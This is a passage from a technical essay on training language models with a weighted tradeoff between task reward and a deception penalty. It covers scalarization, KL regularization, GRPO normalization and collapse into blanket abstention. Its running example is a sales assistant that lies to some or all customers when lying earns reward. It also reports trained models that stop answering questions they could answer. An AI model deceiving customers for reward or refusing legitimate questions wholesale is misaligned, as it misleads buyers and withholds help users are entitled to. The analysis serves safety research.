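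Qiu and colleagues make this point with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). The scores of every mixture add up to 1, so all mixtures tie under equal weights, and one of the pure actions wins under any other weights. If the first score is task reward and the second is honesty, the actions have deception rates of 0.2 and 0.8, and the tie occurs at λ = 1. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum gives developers poor control, since one set of weights corresponds to a range of tradeoffs. They prefer Chebyshev scalarization, which can distinguish between the mixtures.

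Lu and colleagues agree, even though they defend weighted sums. Almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the polytope, where the policy is deterministic. Only weights exactly perpendicular to an edge or face allow a stochastic policy, and the slightest error leads back to a corner. Even with exact weights, the algorithm may return any policy on that edge or face.

Their running example has two states and two actions. Working out its returns from the first state gives three undominated deterministic policies, at (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). As the weight on the first objective rises, the best policy changes from the first to the second at 1/6, and from the second to the third at 1/2. A weight of 0.49 yields (6.5, 8), while 0.51 yields (12.5, 2). These large jumps occur on a convex frontier, in a problem that allows any randomized policy.

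Lu and colleagues also trained a neural network on this example, giving it the weights as an input. Its estimates fluctuated randomly around the corners, but between the first two corners they changed smoothly, whereas the true optimum jumps. A smooth curve from a trained network can therefore be an approximation error, so a gradual fall in deception as λ rises doesn't show that the best policy changes gradually. Lu and colleagues smooth the true optimum by adding a term to the reward that favours randomness, and a KL term can break the ties in a similar way.

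The size of each jump depends on how much of the model's behaviour changes at once. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always differ in the action taken in a single state. For a model that answers many separate prompts, each step between neighbouring corners therefore changes the reply to only one prompt. A large jump occurs only if the replies to many prompts change at the same λ. The exceptions are exact coincidences in the rewards, which an experimenter can easily create by giving every prompt the same payoffs for honesty and deception. The sales assistant jumps from 1 to 0 because it faces the same payoffs with every customer.

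### Greedy decoding

The convexity theorems assume that the model samples its replies. Greedy decoding removes the mixture, so a model that gives a deceptive verdict a probability of 0.4 on every prompt never deceives, and one that gives it 0.51 always does.

But a deterministic model doesn't necessarily bring back the inward bend, because differences between prompts can replace a coin toss. An assistant could, for instance, mislead every customer whose surname begins with a letter from A to J. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove a general version of this in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. They show that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of averages that random policies can if the starting state and each later state vary continuously, so that no single state has a positive probability. For single replies, only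 the prompts need to vary in this way, and a result of this kind is much older.

Real prompts are discrete, but the result holds approximately if there are many of them and none is common. With 1,000 equally likely prompts that share the same payoffs, a deterministic assistant can have any deception rate that is a multiple of 0.001. The non-convexity returns if a test has only a few prompts, or if the model cannot distinguish the prompts on which it should lie from those on which it should be honest.

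### Networks that cannot represent the mixture

The theorems also assume that every stochastic policy is available, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Research on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several prediction tasks, shows how this can matter. Around 2022, several experimental studies found that a well-tuned weighted sum of the tasks' losses matched specialized optimizers. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) showed that a weighted sum still has limits that tuning cannot overcome.

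Hu and colleagues studied linear networks whose shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks, so the tasks must share limited capacity. The achievable results form several curved surfaces, and no weighting reaches some of the balanced compromises in the valleys where these surfaces meet. They also fitted 100,000 one-unit networks with random weightings to predict the torques of three robot arms. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. Two optimizers that combine the gradients of the separate tasks found balanced solutions in the middle.

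They propose choosing randomly between two trained networks, using one with probability t and the other with probability 1 − t for each input. The system's average losses are then exactly the weighted averages of the two networks' losses, which makes the achievable set convex. A developer could do the same with language models by training one at λ = 0.4 and another at λ = 0.6, then sending 40% of customers to the first and the rest to the second. With the payoffs above, this gives D = 0.4 and R = 0.70 without any search for the right λ. The mixture is easy to build from two models, although training one model on a weighted sum does not reliably produce it.

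The robot-arm result is weak evidence about honesty in language models. Hu and colleagues analyse only linear networks whose shared layer is either one unit wide or one unit short of the number of tasks. Their tasks conflict because the network is too small, and a wide enough network would do all of them as well as possible. When lying earns reward, the payoffs create the conflict, so a larger model doesn't remove it. A language model also needs little capacity to mix two verdicts, since it only has to give one of them a probability of 0.4. Mixing two consistent ways of carrying out a long task is harder, so the assumption that the model can mix policies is less safe there.

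Some researchers rely on the theorem without checking this condition. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites Lu and colleagues to justify training with weighted sums. The theorem covers the full set of stationary policies, but the paper's robot controllers are neural networks of a fixed size.

### Averages and individual customers

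The comparison so far has used average scores, but a developer may care instead about what each customer receives. The developer's utility is the rule that turns a pair of scores into one value. Applying it to the policy's average scores gives what researchers call the scalarized expected return. Applying it to each episode and then averaging the results gives the expected scalarized return. The two are equal when the utility is a weighted sum, but otherwise the choice between them matters.

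The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the first method when a policy runs many times and its average performance matters, and the second when the outcome of a single run matters. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the contrast with a commuter, who can accept a rare slow journey if driving is faster on average, and a patient, who cares only about their own treatment. Roijers and colleagues likewise distinguish a policy that serves the same user every time from one that serves a different user in each episode. They give an example in which one policy has 50% higher average returns than another on both objectives, yet has zero utility in every episode.

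Suppose the seller values a sale at its task reward if the deception score is at most 0.4, and at zero otherwise. The two methods then rank the policies differently.

| Policy | Utility of the average scores | Average utility per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Selective | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Deceptive with 40% of customers, otherwise honest | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Deceptive | 0 | 0 |

Judged by averages, the mixture is the best of the four policies. Judged customer by customer, it is worse than complete honesty, because 40% of the sales fail the test and the rest earn only 0.50 each. The selective policy passes the test with every customer. So the convexity theorems don't show that the mixture can replace the selective policy for a seller who judges each sale separately.

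In conversations with several messages, a third method is to apply the utility to each message and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a bad combination of scores is harmful regardless of what happens in the rest of the episode. For example, one outright lie among many true messages could satisfy a limit on the conversation's average deception but would violate a limit on each message.

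### Occasional lies or constant shading

How harm grows with deception determines whether a mixture that misleads 40% of customers is an acceptable substitute for a selective policy that shades 40% of the statements in every reply. If harm is proportional to deception, both do the same total harm and the mixture earns more. If any shading makes a reply useless to the buyer, the mixture is better still, because it makes 40% of replies useless and the selective policy makes all of them useless.

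If outright lies do disproportionate harm, the mixture is worse than the selective policy. Suppose harm is the square of a reply's deception score. The selective policy then does 0.4² = 0.16 of harm per reply, while the mixture does an average of 0.4 × 1² = 0.40. This case seems more plausible for a house sale, because a buyer can allow for some flattering description but not for an invented survey report.

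Squaring the deception score also changes the shape of the frontier. The honest, selective and deceptive policies now have deception scores of 0, 0.16 and 1, with the same rewards as before. At 0.16, the line from honest to deceptive gives a reward of 0.58, which is below the selective policy's 0.62. This puts the selective policy back on the frontier even when the assistant may randomize, and a weighted sum selects it for any penalty between about 0.45 and 0.75. A developer who objects to the mixture on these grounds could therefore build the objection into the deception score, and in this example an ordinary weighted sum would then select the policy they want.

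## The view that regularization and varied prompts make the change gradual

Random choice does not remove the jump because R − λD is linear in a policy's probabilities, and a linear score is highest at an extreme. But the sales assistant is an unusually simple case, because nothing ties it to a reference model and lying adds the same 0.50 to its reward with every customer. Supporters of the third explanation point out that developers often train with a KL term and that real prompts differ in how much reward lying adds. Either is enough, in theory, to make the best policy change gradually with λ.

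### The best policy under a KL term

For a single prompt x, a developer who adds a KL term maximizes

Σ π(y|x)[r(x, y) − λd(x, y)] − β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where the sums run over all replies y, π_ref is the reference model and log is the natural logarithm. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's replies, derives the maximizer for any reward, so r − λd can take the place of the reward. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier ν. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

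r(x, y) − λd(x, y) − β(log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + ν = 0.

Solving for π(y|x) and choosing ν so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λd(x, y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all replies. The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the penalized reward. An extra β of penalized reward multiplies a reply's odds by e, or about 2.72.

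This optimum is unique because the KL divergence is strictly convex, which makes the whole objective strictly concave. If two different policies tied for the highest score, their average would score higher than both, which is impossible. Uniqueness also means the best policy cannot jump as λ changes, because the policies just before and just after a jump would both be optimal at the λ where it happened. Without the KL term, the best policy does jump at λ = 0.5, where honesty, deception and every mixture of them tie.

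Dymetman (2026) proves the formula without calculus in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Any policy's score equals the maximum score minus β times the KL divergence from that policy to the one in the formula. This divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy reaches the maximum.

Lu and colleagues also add a strongly concave term to the reward. They report that their algorithm gives similar results across random seeds on simulated robots, unlike other methods based on weighted sums.

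### How fast deception falls

The formula also gives the speed of the change. When λ rises slightly, the probability of reply y changes at the rate −π(y|x)(d(x, y) − D)/β, where D is the average deception on this prompt. Replies that are more deceptive than average lose probability, and the rest gain it. Multiplying by d(x, y) and adding up over replies gives

dD/dλ = −Var(d)/β,

where Var(d) is the variance of the deception score under the current policy. Dymetman does not state this formula, but it follows from the paper's result that the derivative of log Z is an average.

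A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so D cannot fall faster than 1/(4β) per unit of λ. At β = 0.1, raising λ by 0.01 lowers D by at most 0.025. This limit holds for each prompt and therefore for the average over prompts. At β = 0.001, the same calculation gives a limit of 2.5, which does not constrain D because D cannot fall by more than 1.

Suppose the assistant has only two replies, an honest one that earns 0.5 and a deceptive one that earns 1. Let p be the probability of the deceptive reply. Dividing one reply's formula by the other's cancels Z(x) and leaves

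log[p/(1 − p)] = (0.5 − λ)/β + log[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)].

This is a logistic curve, p = σ((0.5 − λ)/β + log-odds under the reference model), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent expression for a model that chooses between answering and abstaining. The model's log-odds of answering equal the reference model's log-odds plus the expected payoff of answering divided by β.

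For p to fall from 90% to 10%, the log-odds must fall from 2.197 to −2.197. This requires λ to increase by 4.39β, which is 0.44 at β = 0.1 and 0.044 at β = 0.01. The table shows the deception rate for a reference model that lies half the time. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

| λ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
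| 0.45 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.49 | 52% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 48% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 38% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 27% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The values in all three columns follow smooth curves, but a developer who tried penalties 0.05 apart would see a gradual change only in the first. To hold deception between 40% and 60%, the developer must set λ within a band 0.81β wide, which is less than 0.001 when β = 0.001.

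The reference model shifts the curve sideways. The best policy lies 50% of the time at λ = 0.5 + β × log[p_ref/(1 − p_ref)]. If the reference model lies 1% of the time, its log-odds of lying are −4.60, and at β = 0.1 the midpoint moves from 0.5 to about 0.04. The best policy then lies 60% of the time with no penalty and 10% of the time at λ = 0.26. At β = 0.01 the midpoint only moves to 0.454.

An experiment by Cundy and Gleave also supports this view. Their labelling scheme gave a reward of 2 for a lie that escaped a lie detector and 1 for the truth. They started from a model that its developer had already trained to be honest. With a strong enough KL term, GRPO produced honest policies despite the higher reward for undetected lies.

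D can fall gradually without the model adopting the selective policy, which shades 40% of the statements in each reply. Suppose the reference model gives the honest, selective and deceptive replies a probability of one third each. At λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the best policy gives them 41%, 18% and 41%. Its deception rate is 0.48, mostly from outright lies to some customers. The selective reply is likely under the best policy only if the reference model already gives it a high probability. If the reference model gives it 90%, the best policy gives it 80% at β = 0.1 but only 0.3% at β = 0.01.

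### Prompts on which lying pays differently

Differences between prompts can smooth the change with no KL term at all. Let g(x) be the gain from lying on prompt x, meaning the reward of the best deceptive reply minus that of the best honest one, with d = 1 for the lie and d = 0 for the truth. Lying is the better choice when g(x) exceeds λ, so

D(λ) = the share of prompts whose gain exceeds λ.

Each prompt still switches from deception to honesty at a single penalty, but that penalty varies across prompts. If gains range evenly from 0 to 1, then D = 1 − λ, and raising λ from 0.45 to 0.55 cuts deception from 55% to 45%. If every gain is 0.5, the same increase cuts it from 100% to 0%. If half the prompts have a gain of 0.5 and the other half range evenly from 0 to 1, deception falls from 77.5% to 22.5%. A single jump at λ = 0.5 accounts for 50 points of that fall, because the size of a jump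 equals the share of prompts that have the same gain.

The highest reward at a given deception rate D comes from lying on the prompts where lying adds the most reward, so each further lie adds less than the one before. If the gains from lying are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the frontier is R = R_honest + D − D²/2, where R_honest is the reward for complete honesty. Its slope falls steadily from 1 to 0 as D rises, so the frontier bows outward even though each prompt has only one honest and one deceptive reply.

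The share-of-prompts formula is simple arithmetic, not a published theorem, but a close analogue applies to the reward scheme of Mohamadi and colleagues. A model that is right with probability q expects a reward of q − λ(1 − q) from answering and 0 from "I don't know", so it should answer only when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The share of questions it answers is the share on which its confidence exceeds that threshold. If confidence ranges evenly from 0 to 1, that share is 1/(1 + λ), which falls gradually as λ rises. If confidence is 0.8 on every question, the model should answer everything until λ reaches 4 and nothing after that. Their results on logic puzzles suggest that trained models do separate prompts in this way, since with λ = 1 the model abstained on 60% of the complex puzzles and 10% of the simpler ones.

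Whether the gains from lying vary enough across prompts to make the change gradual depends on the task. They should vary widely in Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, where lying earns more reward on functions whose bugs are harder to expose.

With both regularization and varied prompts, the deception rate is the average of σ((g(x) − λ)/β + log-odds under the reference model) over all prompts. The KL term smooths each prompt's step, and the variation in gains spreads the steps out. If the gains cover a range much wider than 4.39β, their spread determines how gradual the change is, and β has little effect. Greedy decoding makes each step sharp again, but the steps still occur at different penalties.

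### KL coefficients in current practice

The case for the KL term is much weaker at the coefficients developers use. Among recent runs, *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, is at the high end with β = 0.1. *PAIR* (2026), on agents that use tools over several turns, sets β = 0.01, which it calls a light anchor. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *Euston* (2026) both report 0.001. *Euston*'s aim is close to honesty training, since it uses GRPO to stop an 8-billion-parameter model from going along with false mathematical claims. It calls 0.001 low and, because this gives the model so much freedom to move, measures the model's general abilities after training. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range.

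Many developers leave out the KL term. *Olmo 3* (2025) removes it "as a common practice" and reports neither over-optimization nor unstable training as a result. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), recent large open RL systems have converged on omitting it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) lists a KL weight of 0. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared runs with and without the term, found little difference in the final score and kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the term's strength by domain and finds that a weak term, or none, can work better for mathematics.

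| β | Increase in λ that cuts deception from 90% to 10% | Midpoint if the reference model lies 1% of the time | Runs with this β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 | *ReviewGuard* |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.454 | *PAIR* |
| 0.001 | 0.0044 | 0.495 | *DeepSeek-R1*, *Euston* |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *Olmo 3*, *Mellum2 Technical Report* |

The values in the middle columns come from applying the logistic curve to the sales assistant's payoffs, and these projects did not measure them. Most of the runs trained reasoning on problems with checkable answers. A developer who wanted to preserve a reference model's honesty might choose a larger β.

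Even a positive β may not keep the model near its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. If each stage reached its optimum, n stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(n(r − λd)/β), as would a single stage with coefficient β/n. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the reward came only at the end of an episode. But the KL term in that experiment penalized distance from the policy that had just generated the training replies, so it slowed each update without holding the model near any fixed behaviour.

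*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularization prevents collapse because the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, but point out that differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a coefficient of 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. Both statements are true, but the second matters more in practice. At β = 0.001 and λ = 0.45, the optimum favours the deceptive reply by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, so no one would ever sample the honest reply, even though its probability is nonzero.

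### Where GRPO departs from the formula

The logistic curve describes the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, but standard GRPO optimizes something different. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policies at which GRPO would stop making changes, ignoring its limit on the size of updates. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages in a group of two depend only on which reward is higher, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

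Vojnovic and Yun show that, with two replies, fixed rewards and very large groups, standard GRPO gives the better reply a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however small its lead. At β = 0.1 that is 99%. The sales assistant would lie at least 99% of the time at λ = 0.49 and at most 1% of the time at λ = 0.51, where the logistic curve gives 52% and 48%. An honest reference model does little to prevent this, because the 99% minimum holds for any reference model that lies at all. On a single prompt, standard GRPO therefore restores the jump that the KL term was supposed to remove.

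Noisy rewards can soften this result. With groups of two, the outcome depends on β divided by a margin, which is how much more often one reply outscores the other. If the grader's scores vary at random, the margin shrinks gradually to zero as λ approaches 0.5, and the policy moves gradually with it towards the reference model. Developers can also remove the cause of the result by not dividing by the standard deviation, as *Olmo 3* and Mohamadi and colleagues do. Vojnovic and Yun find that omitting this division and correcting the KL penalty together yield preferences like those in the exponential formula. With or without the division, variation between prompts smooths the change. Standardizing the rewards within a group doesn't alter which reply is better, so each prompt still switches at its own gain.

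Algorithms estimate the KL penalty from samples, which can bias its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four common ways of adding the estimate and found that only one gives the right gradient on average. GRPO's usual method is biased, although it trained stably. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adjusts its estimator to remove the bias. Another of the four methods adds the log-ratio of the trained and reference models' probabilities to the loss. Its average gradient is zero, so even β = 1 would produce no systematic pull toward the reference model. A published β is therefore a poor guide to how gradual the change will be unless the paper also explains how the KL term is computed.

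### Reaching the optimum and separating the prompts

Training must also find the optimum, which is harder when β is small. At λ = 0.5, with a reference model that lies half the time, the best policy lies half the time too. By Dymetman's identity, a policy that always lies scores only β × log 2 less. The gap is 0.069 at β = 0.1 but 0.0007 at β = 0.001, which sampling noise could easily hide. The model must also be able to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if it cannot, a small β drives training toward a policy that concentrates on very few replies.

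Varied prompts make the change gradual only if the model can distinguish prompts where lying gains more from those where it gains less. At λ = 0.5, for example, the model must lie where the gain is 0.6 and stay honest where it is 0.4. If it cannot tell such prompts apart, gains spread evenly from 0 to 1 have the same effect as a single gain of 0.5, and the best policy drops from 100% deception to 0 at λ = 0.5.

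Even when a model can tell the prompts apart, they share parameters, so training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others. Che and colleagues prove that training settles at the logistic optimum, without collapse, if each prompt has its own adjustable log-odds. They also prove that when prompts share parameters, the KL term fails to prevent collapse under some conditions.

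## The view that training dynamics cause the jump

A KL term and varied prompts can make the best policy change gradually with λ, but a training run may not reach that policy. Supporters of the fourth explanation argue that runs often miss it because training stops correcting replies that have become rare. A run can then end at complete honesty, complete deception or constant refusal even though an intermediate policy would score higher, and a small change in λ can determine which extreme it reaches.

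### How a rare reply drops out of training

A model gives each option a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). Language models do this for every token, but the argument is easier to follow if each whole reply counts as one option.

With two replies, the probability of lying is p = σ(v), where v is the logit of the lie minus the logit of the honest reply. If the lie scores a after the penalty and the honest reply scores b, the average score is b + p(a − b). As v increases, the average score changes at the rate

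p(1 − p)(a − b).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so the same difference in score produces a gradient 250 times smaller. The gradient is smaller because unlikely replies are rarely sampled. A reply with probability 0.001 is absent from 99.2% of GRPO's groups of eight, and if all the replies in such a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

This effect is called saturation. With two replies and fixed scores, it only slows training, because the gradient still points towards the better reply. With three replies, training can move towards the wrong extreme. The gradient on each logit is p_j(r_j − J), where p_j is the reply's probability, r_j is its score and J is the current average score, so the logit of a common reply with a small advantage can grow faster than that of a rare reply with a large advantage.

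In the variant of the sales assistant with diminishing returns, the intermediate, selective reply has the highest score at penalties of both λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. Suppose the model starts by giving the selective reply a probability of 2% and each of the others 49%. Compared with the selective reply's logit, the deceptive reply's logit rises about 13 times as fast at λ = 0.4, and the honest reply's rises about 11 times as fast at λ = 0.6. Training therefore moves toward deception at λ = 0.4 and honesty at λ = 0.6, rather than toward the selective reply.

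With exact gradients, the model would eventually come to favor the selective reply, but a rough calculation for λ = 0.4 suggests that this takes dozens of times as many steps as becoming 90% deceptive. In the meantime, the selective reply's probability falls below 1%, so more than 92% of groups of eight replies don't include it.

### Why the KL term does not prevent collapse

Che and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument, using the same abstention reward as Mohamadi and colleagues (+1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining). A model that is right with probability q gets an average reward of m(q) = q − λ(1 − q) for answering, so it should answer only if q exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.818 at λ = 4.5.

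Let the model answer with probability p = σ(v), and let v₀ be the reference model's log-odds of answering. For one prompt, the gradient of the reward and the KL term together is

p(1 − p)[m(q) − β(v − v₀)].

The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back toward the reference model. Saturation weakens both equally. For example, with β = 0.001, a reference model that answers 88% of the time (v₀ = 2) and a trained model that answers 0.09% of the time (v = −7), the pull inside the brackets grows to 0.009, but multiplying by p(1 − p) reduces it to 0.000008. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, weakens in the same way. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, keeps its pull, but developers don't normally use it.

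Saturation alone doesn't cause the collapse, because a model with a separate parameter for each prompt still settles at the smooth optimum, where the brackets equal zero. In a simulation of this case with β = 0.001, the policy answered 25.9% of questions, the same share as the best policy.

Che and colleagues show that collapse requires three conditions, and that removing any one of them prevents it in the class of policies they analyse:

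- Answering every question loses score on average, because average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- The prompts share a limited readout, meaning that the same few parameters turn a bounded confidence signal into a decision to answer.
- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.

Suppose the model is right 25% of the time on 80% of the questions and 95% of the time on the rest. At λ = 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.125 on average and answering an easy one scores 0.725, so answering everything averages about −2.36 per question. Training therefore lowers a shared parameter for the general willingness to answer, and the model answers fewer easy questions as well as fewer hard ones. By the time it could learn to tell easy questions from hard ones, it answers so rarely that little gradient remains.

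Average reward rises from −2.36 toward zero as the model stops answering, so a developer who plots only reward sees steady improvement and misses the problem.

Che and colleagues also calculate a critical β, which is the starting policy's average loss divided by the KL divergence of total abstention from that policy. For any smaller β, total abstention scores higher than the starting policy even after the KL penalty. In a model they fitted to public benchmark results, the critical value is 0.139 if the starting policy answers 80% of questions, 0.116 at 88% and 0.041 at 99.9%. Most KL coefficients in current use are smaller. But the calculation compares total abstention with the starting policy rather than the best one, so it shows that the KL penalty allows a collapse but doesn't show that one must happen.

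### When group normalization replaces the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change the effective penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that one reply in a group of G answers the question, earning r, and the others abstain, earning 0. The mean reward is r/G and the standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight replies, these advantages are +2.65 and −2.65 for every penalty λ. Once answers are rare, the model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, even if the developer set it to 4.5 or 9.

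The threshold for answering then moves from λ/(1 + λ) to one half. At λ = 4.5, the model should abstain on questions it gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, but the updates push it to answer them. The push reverses when answers are common enough for several to appear in each group. If each prompt has its own parameter, the answer rate on these questions therefore settles on the order of 1/G, and the group size G, not λ, determines how often the model answers. Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a four-parameter gate on a real model's confidence signal and graded answers. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same average update.

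The substitution is harmless if the designed penalty is already 1. *TIAR* (2026), a method for teaching models to abstain, starts with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, and calculates that its threshold is 0.5 regardless of question difficulty.

The distortion isn't limited to abstention. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the division rescales each prompt's update by a factor that depends on the current policy and the sampled replies, so the average GRPO update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that the division can also erase the difference between satisfying one of two goals and satisfying both. They also find that if one goal is much easier than the other, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights. Sweeping λ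 may therefore fail to sweep the tradeoff that the updates actually make.

Omitting the division restores the designed penalty but doesn't remove saturation. Another common technique is to discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and sample new ones. This doesn't help either. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average reward-driven change per sampled reply unchanged.

### Simulations and language models

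Che and colleagues simulated a model that answers half its questions with 90% accuracy and the other half with 20% accuracy, and receives only a noisy signal of which half each question comes from. They trained it for 10,000 steps at λ = 4.5 and β = 0.001, then tested it with greedy decoding. The last column gives results for their proposed repair.

| Quality of the confidence signal | Share of questions the best policy answers | Share answered after training with abstention | Share answered after training a confidence report |
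|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

At λ = 1 the simulated model did not collapse, because its average accuracy of 55% exceeds the threshold of 50%. The clearest case of a trained policy jumping while the best policy barely changes is between λ = 3.5 and λ = 4. For every λ up to 3.5, the greedy policy answered some questions within 10 units of simulated time. At λ = 4, this took 7,400 units with a strong signal, 21,000 with a medium one and more than 10 million with a weak one. The threshold for the best policy rises only from 0.778 to 0.800 between these penalties.

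For their tests on language models, Che and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models and short factual questions. They restricted the first token to a symbol for answering or one for refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. The training set was 80% questions the model usually got wrong and 20% questions it almost always got right. To avoid GRPO's division, they used RLOO, which compares each reply's reward with the average of the others.

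They then measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 held-out questions that it could answer well. In all three seeds, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to respond, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. In a control run, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

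The 7-billion-parameter model, trained with one seed, also collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Stopping at step 5,000 would have produced a model that refuses everything, while stopping at step 8,000 would have produced one that answers most easy questions. These runs show that training can reach an extreme and later leave it without a change in the penalty. They don't include a sweep over λ, so they don't show a jump between neighbouring penalties in a full language model.

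### A scored confidence report

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, it earns

αY + 1 − (Y − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far the stated confidence c is from the outcome. If the model is right with probability q, the gradient with respect to c is 2(q − c), which has no factor of p(1 − p) and is zero only when c = q. After training, the developer withholds every answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), and can change λ without retraining.

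The weight α on correct answers must exceed 1. With α = 0, a model with accurate confidence can raise its score by getting worse at any question it answers correctly less than half the time, because confidently predicting failure scores better than honestly reporting uncertainty.

With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 78–81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. In both models, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the tests don't show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words. The repair also depends on an outcome that a grader can check, so it suits factual questions better than sales pitches, where the developer often cannot verify whether the model concealed something.

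### A maze with a safe square

A second collapse mechanism does not require a mixture of easy and hard prompts. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to walk through mazes. The network earns 1 for reaching the goal within 50 steps, c for retreating to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Subtracting c from these rewards and dividing by 1 − c gives the abstention rule of Che and colleagues with λ = c/(1 − c).

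| Fallback reward c | Equivalent λ | Result with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | The network stops using the safe square and makes many errors |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | It keeps some success, but progress stalls and retreating remains the most common outcome |
| 0.3 or more | 0.43 or more | It always retreats |

The network's initial success rate was close to 0.2, which explains where the change occurs. If c is above the current success rate, retreating yields more reward on average than trying, so the network tries less and gets little practice at solving mazes. If c is well below it, the network stops retreating.

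Frontier geometry doesn't account for this result. Every maze has a path to the goal within the time limit, so an ideal policy reaches the goal every time and is best for any c below 1. The trained policy goes from one extreme to the other across the three rows, even though the best policy is the same in all of them. A small network may not be able to match that policy, but it did better on the same mazes when trained with a different objective.

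Entropy bonuses didn't help. At c = 0.4, GRPO ended in constant retreat at every bonus strength tested. RLOO did the same, except at the largest bonus, where it ended in constant error.

### The logarithmic objective

Arora and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability that remains on the other outcomes. Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximizes for each task

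(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. The gradient of log p_S is the gradient of p_S divided by p_S, which cancels the factor that makes rare successes count for so little. Suppose a policy succeeds 2% of the time and splits the rest equally between falling back and failing, with c = 0.4. The ordinary gradient raises the logit for falling back almost six times as fast as the logit for success. The logarithmic one raises the logit for success and lowers the one for falling back.

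Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with a sentence in each prompt indicating how cautious to be. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, raising c from 0 to 0.8, the most cautious setting, cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while success fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The settings in between produced intermediate amounts of caution, so one model could follow several policies along the tradeoff.

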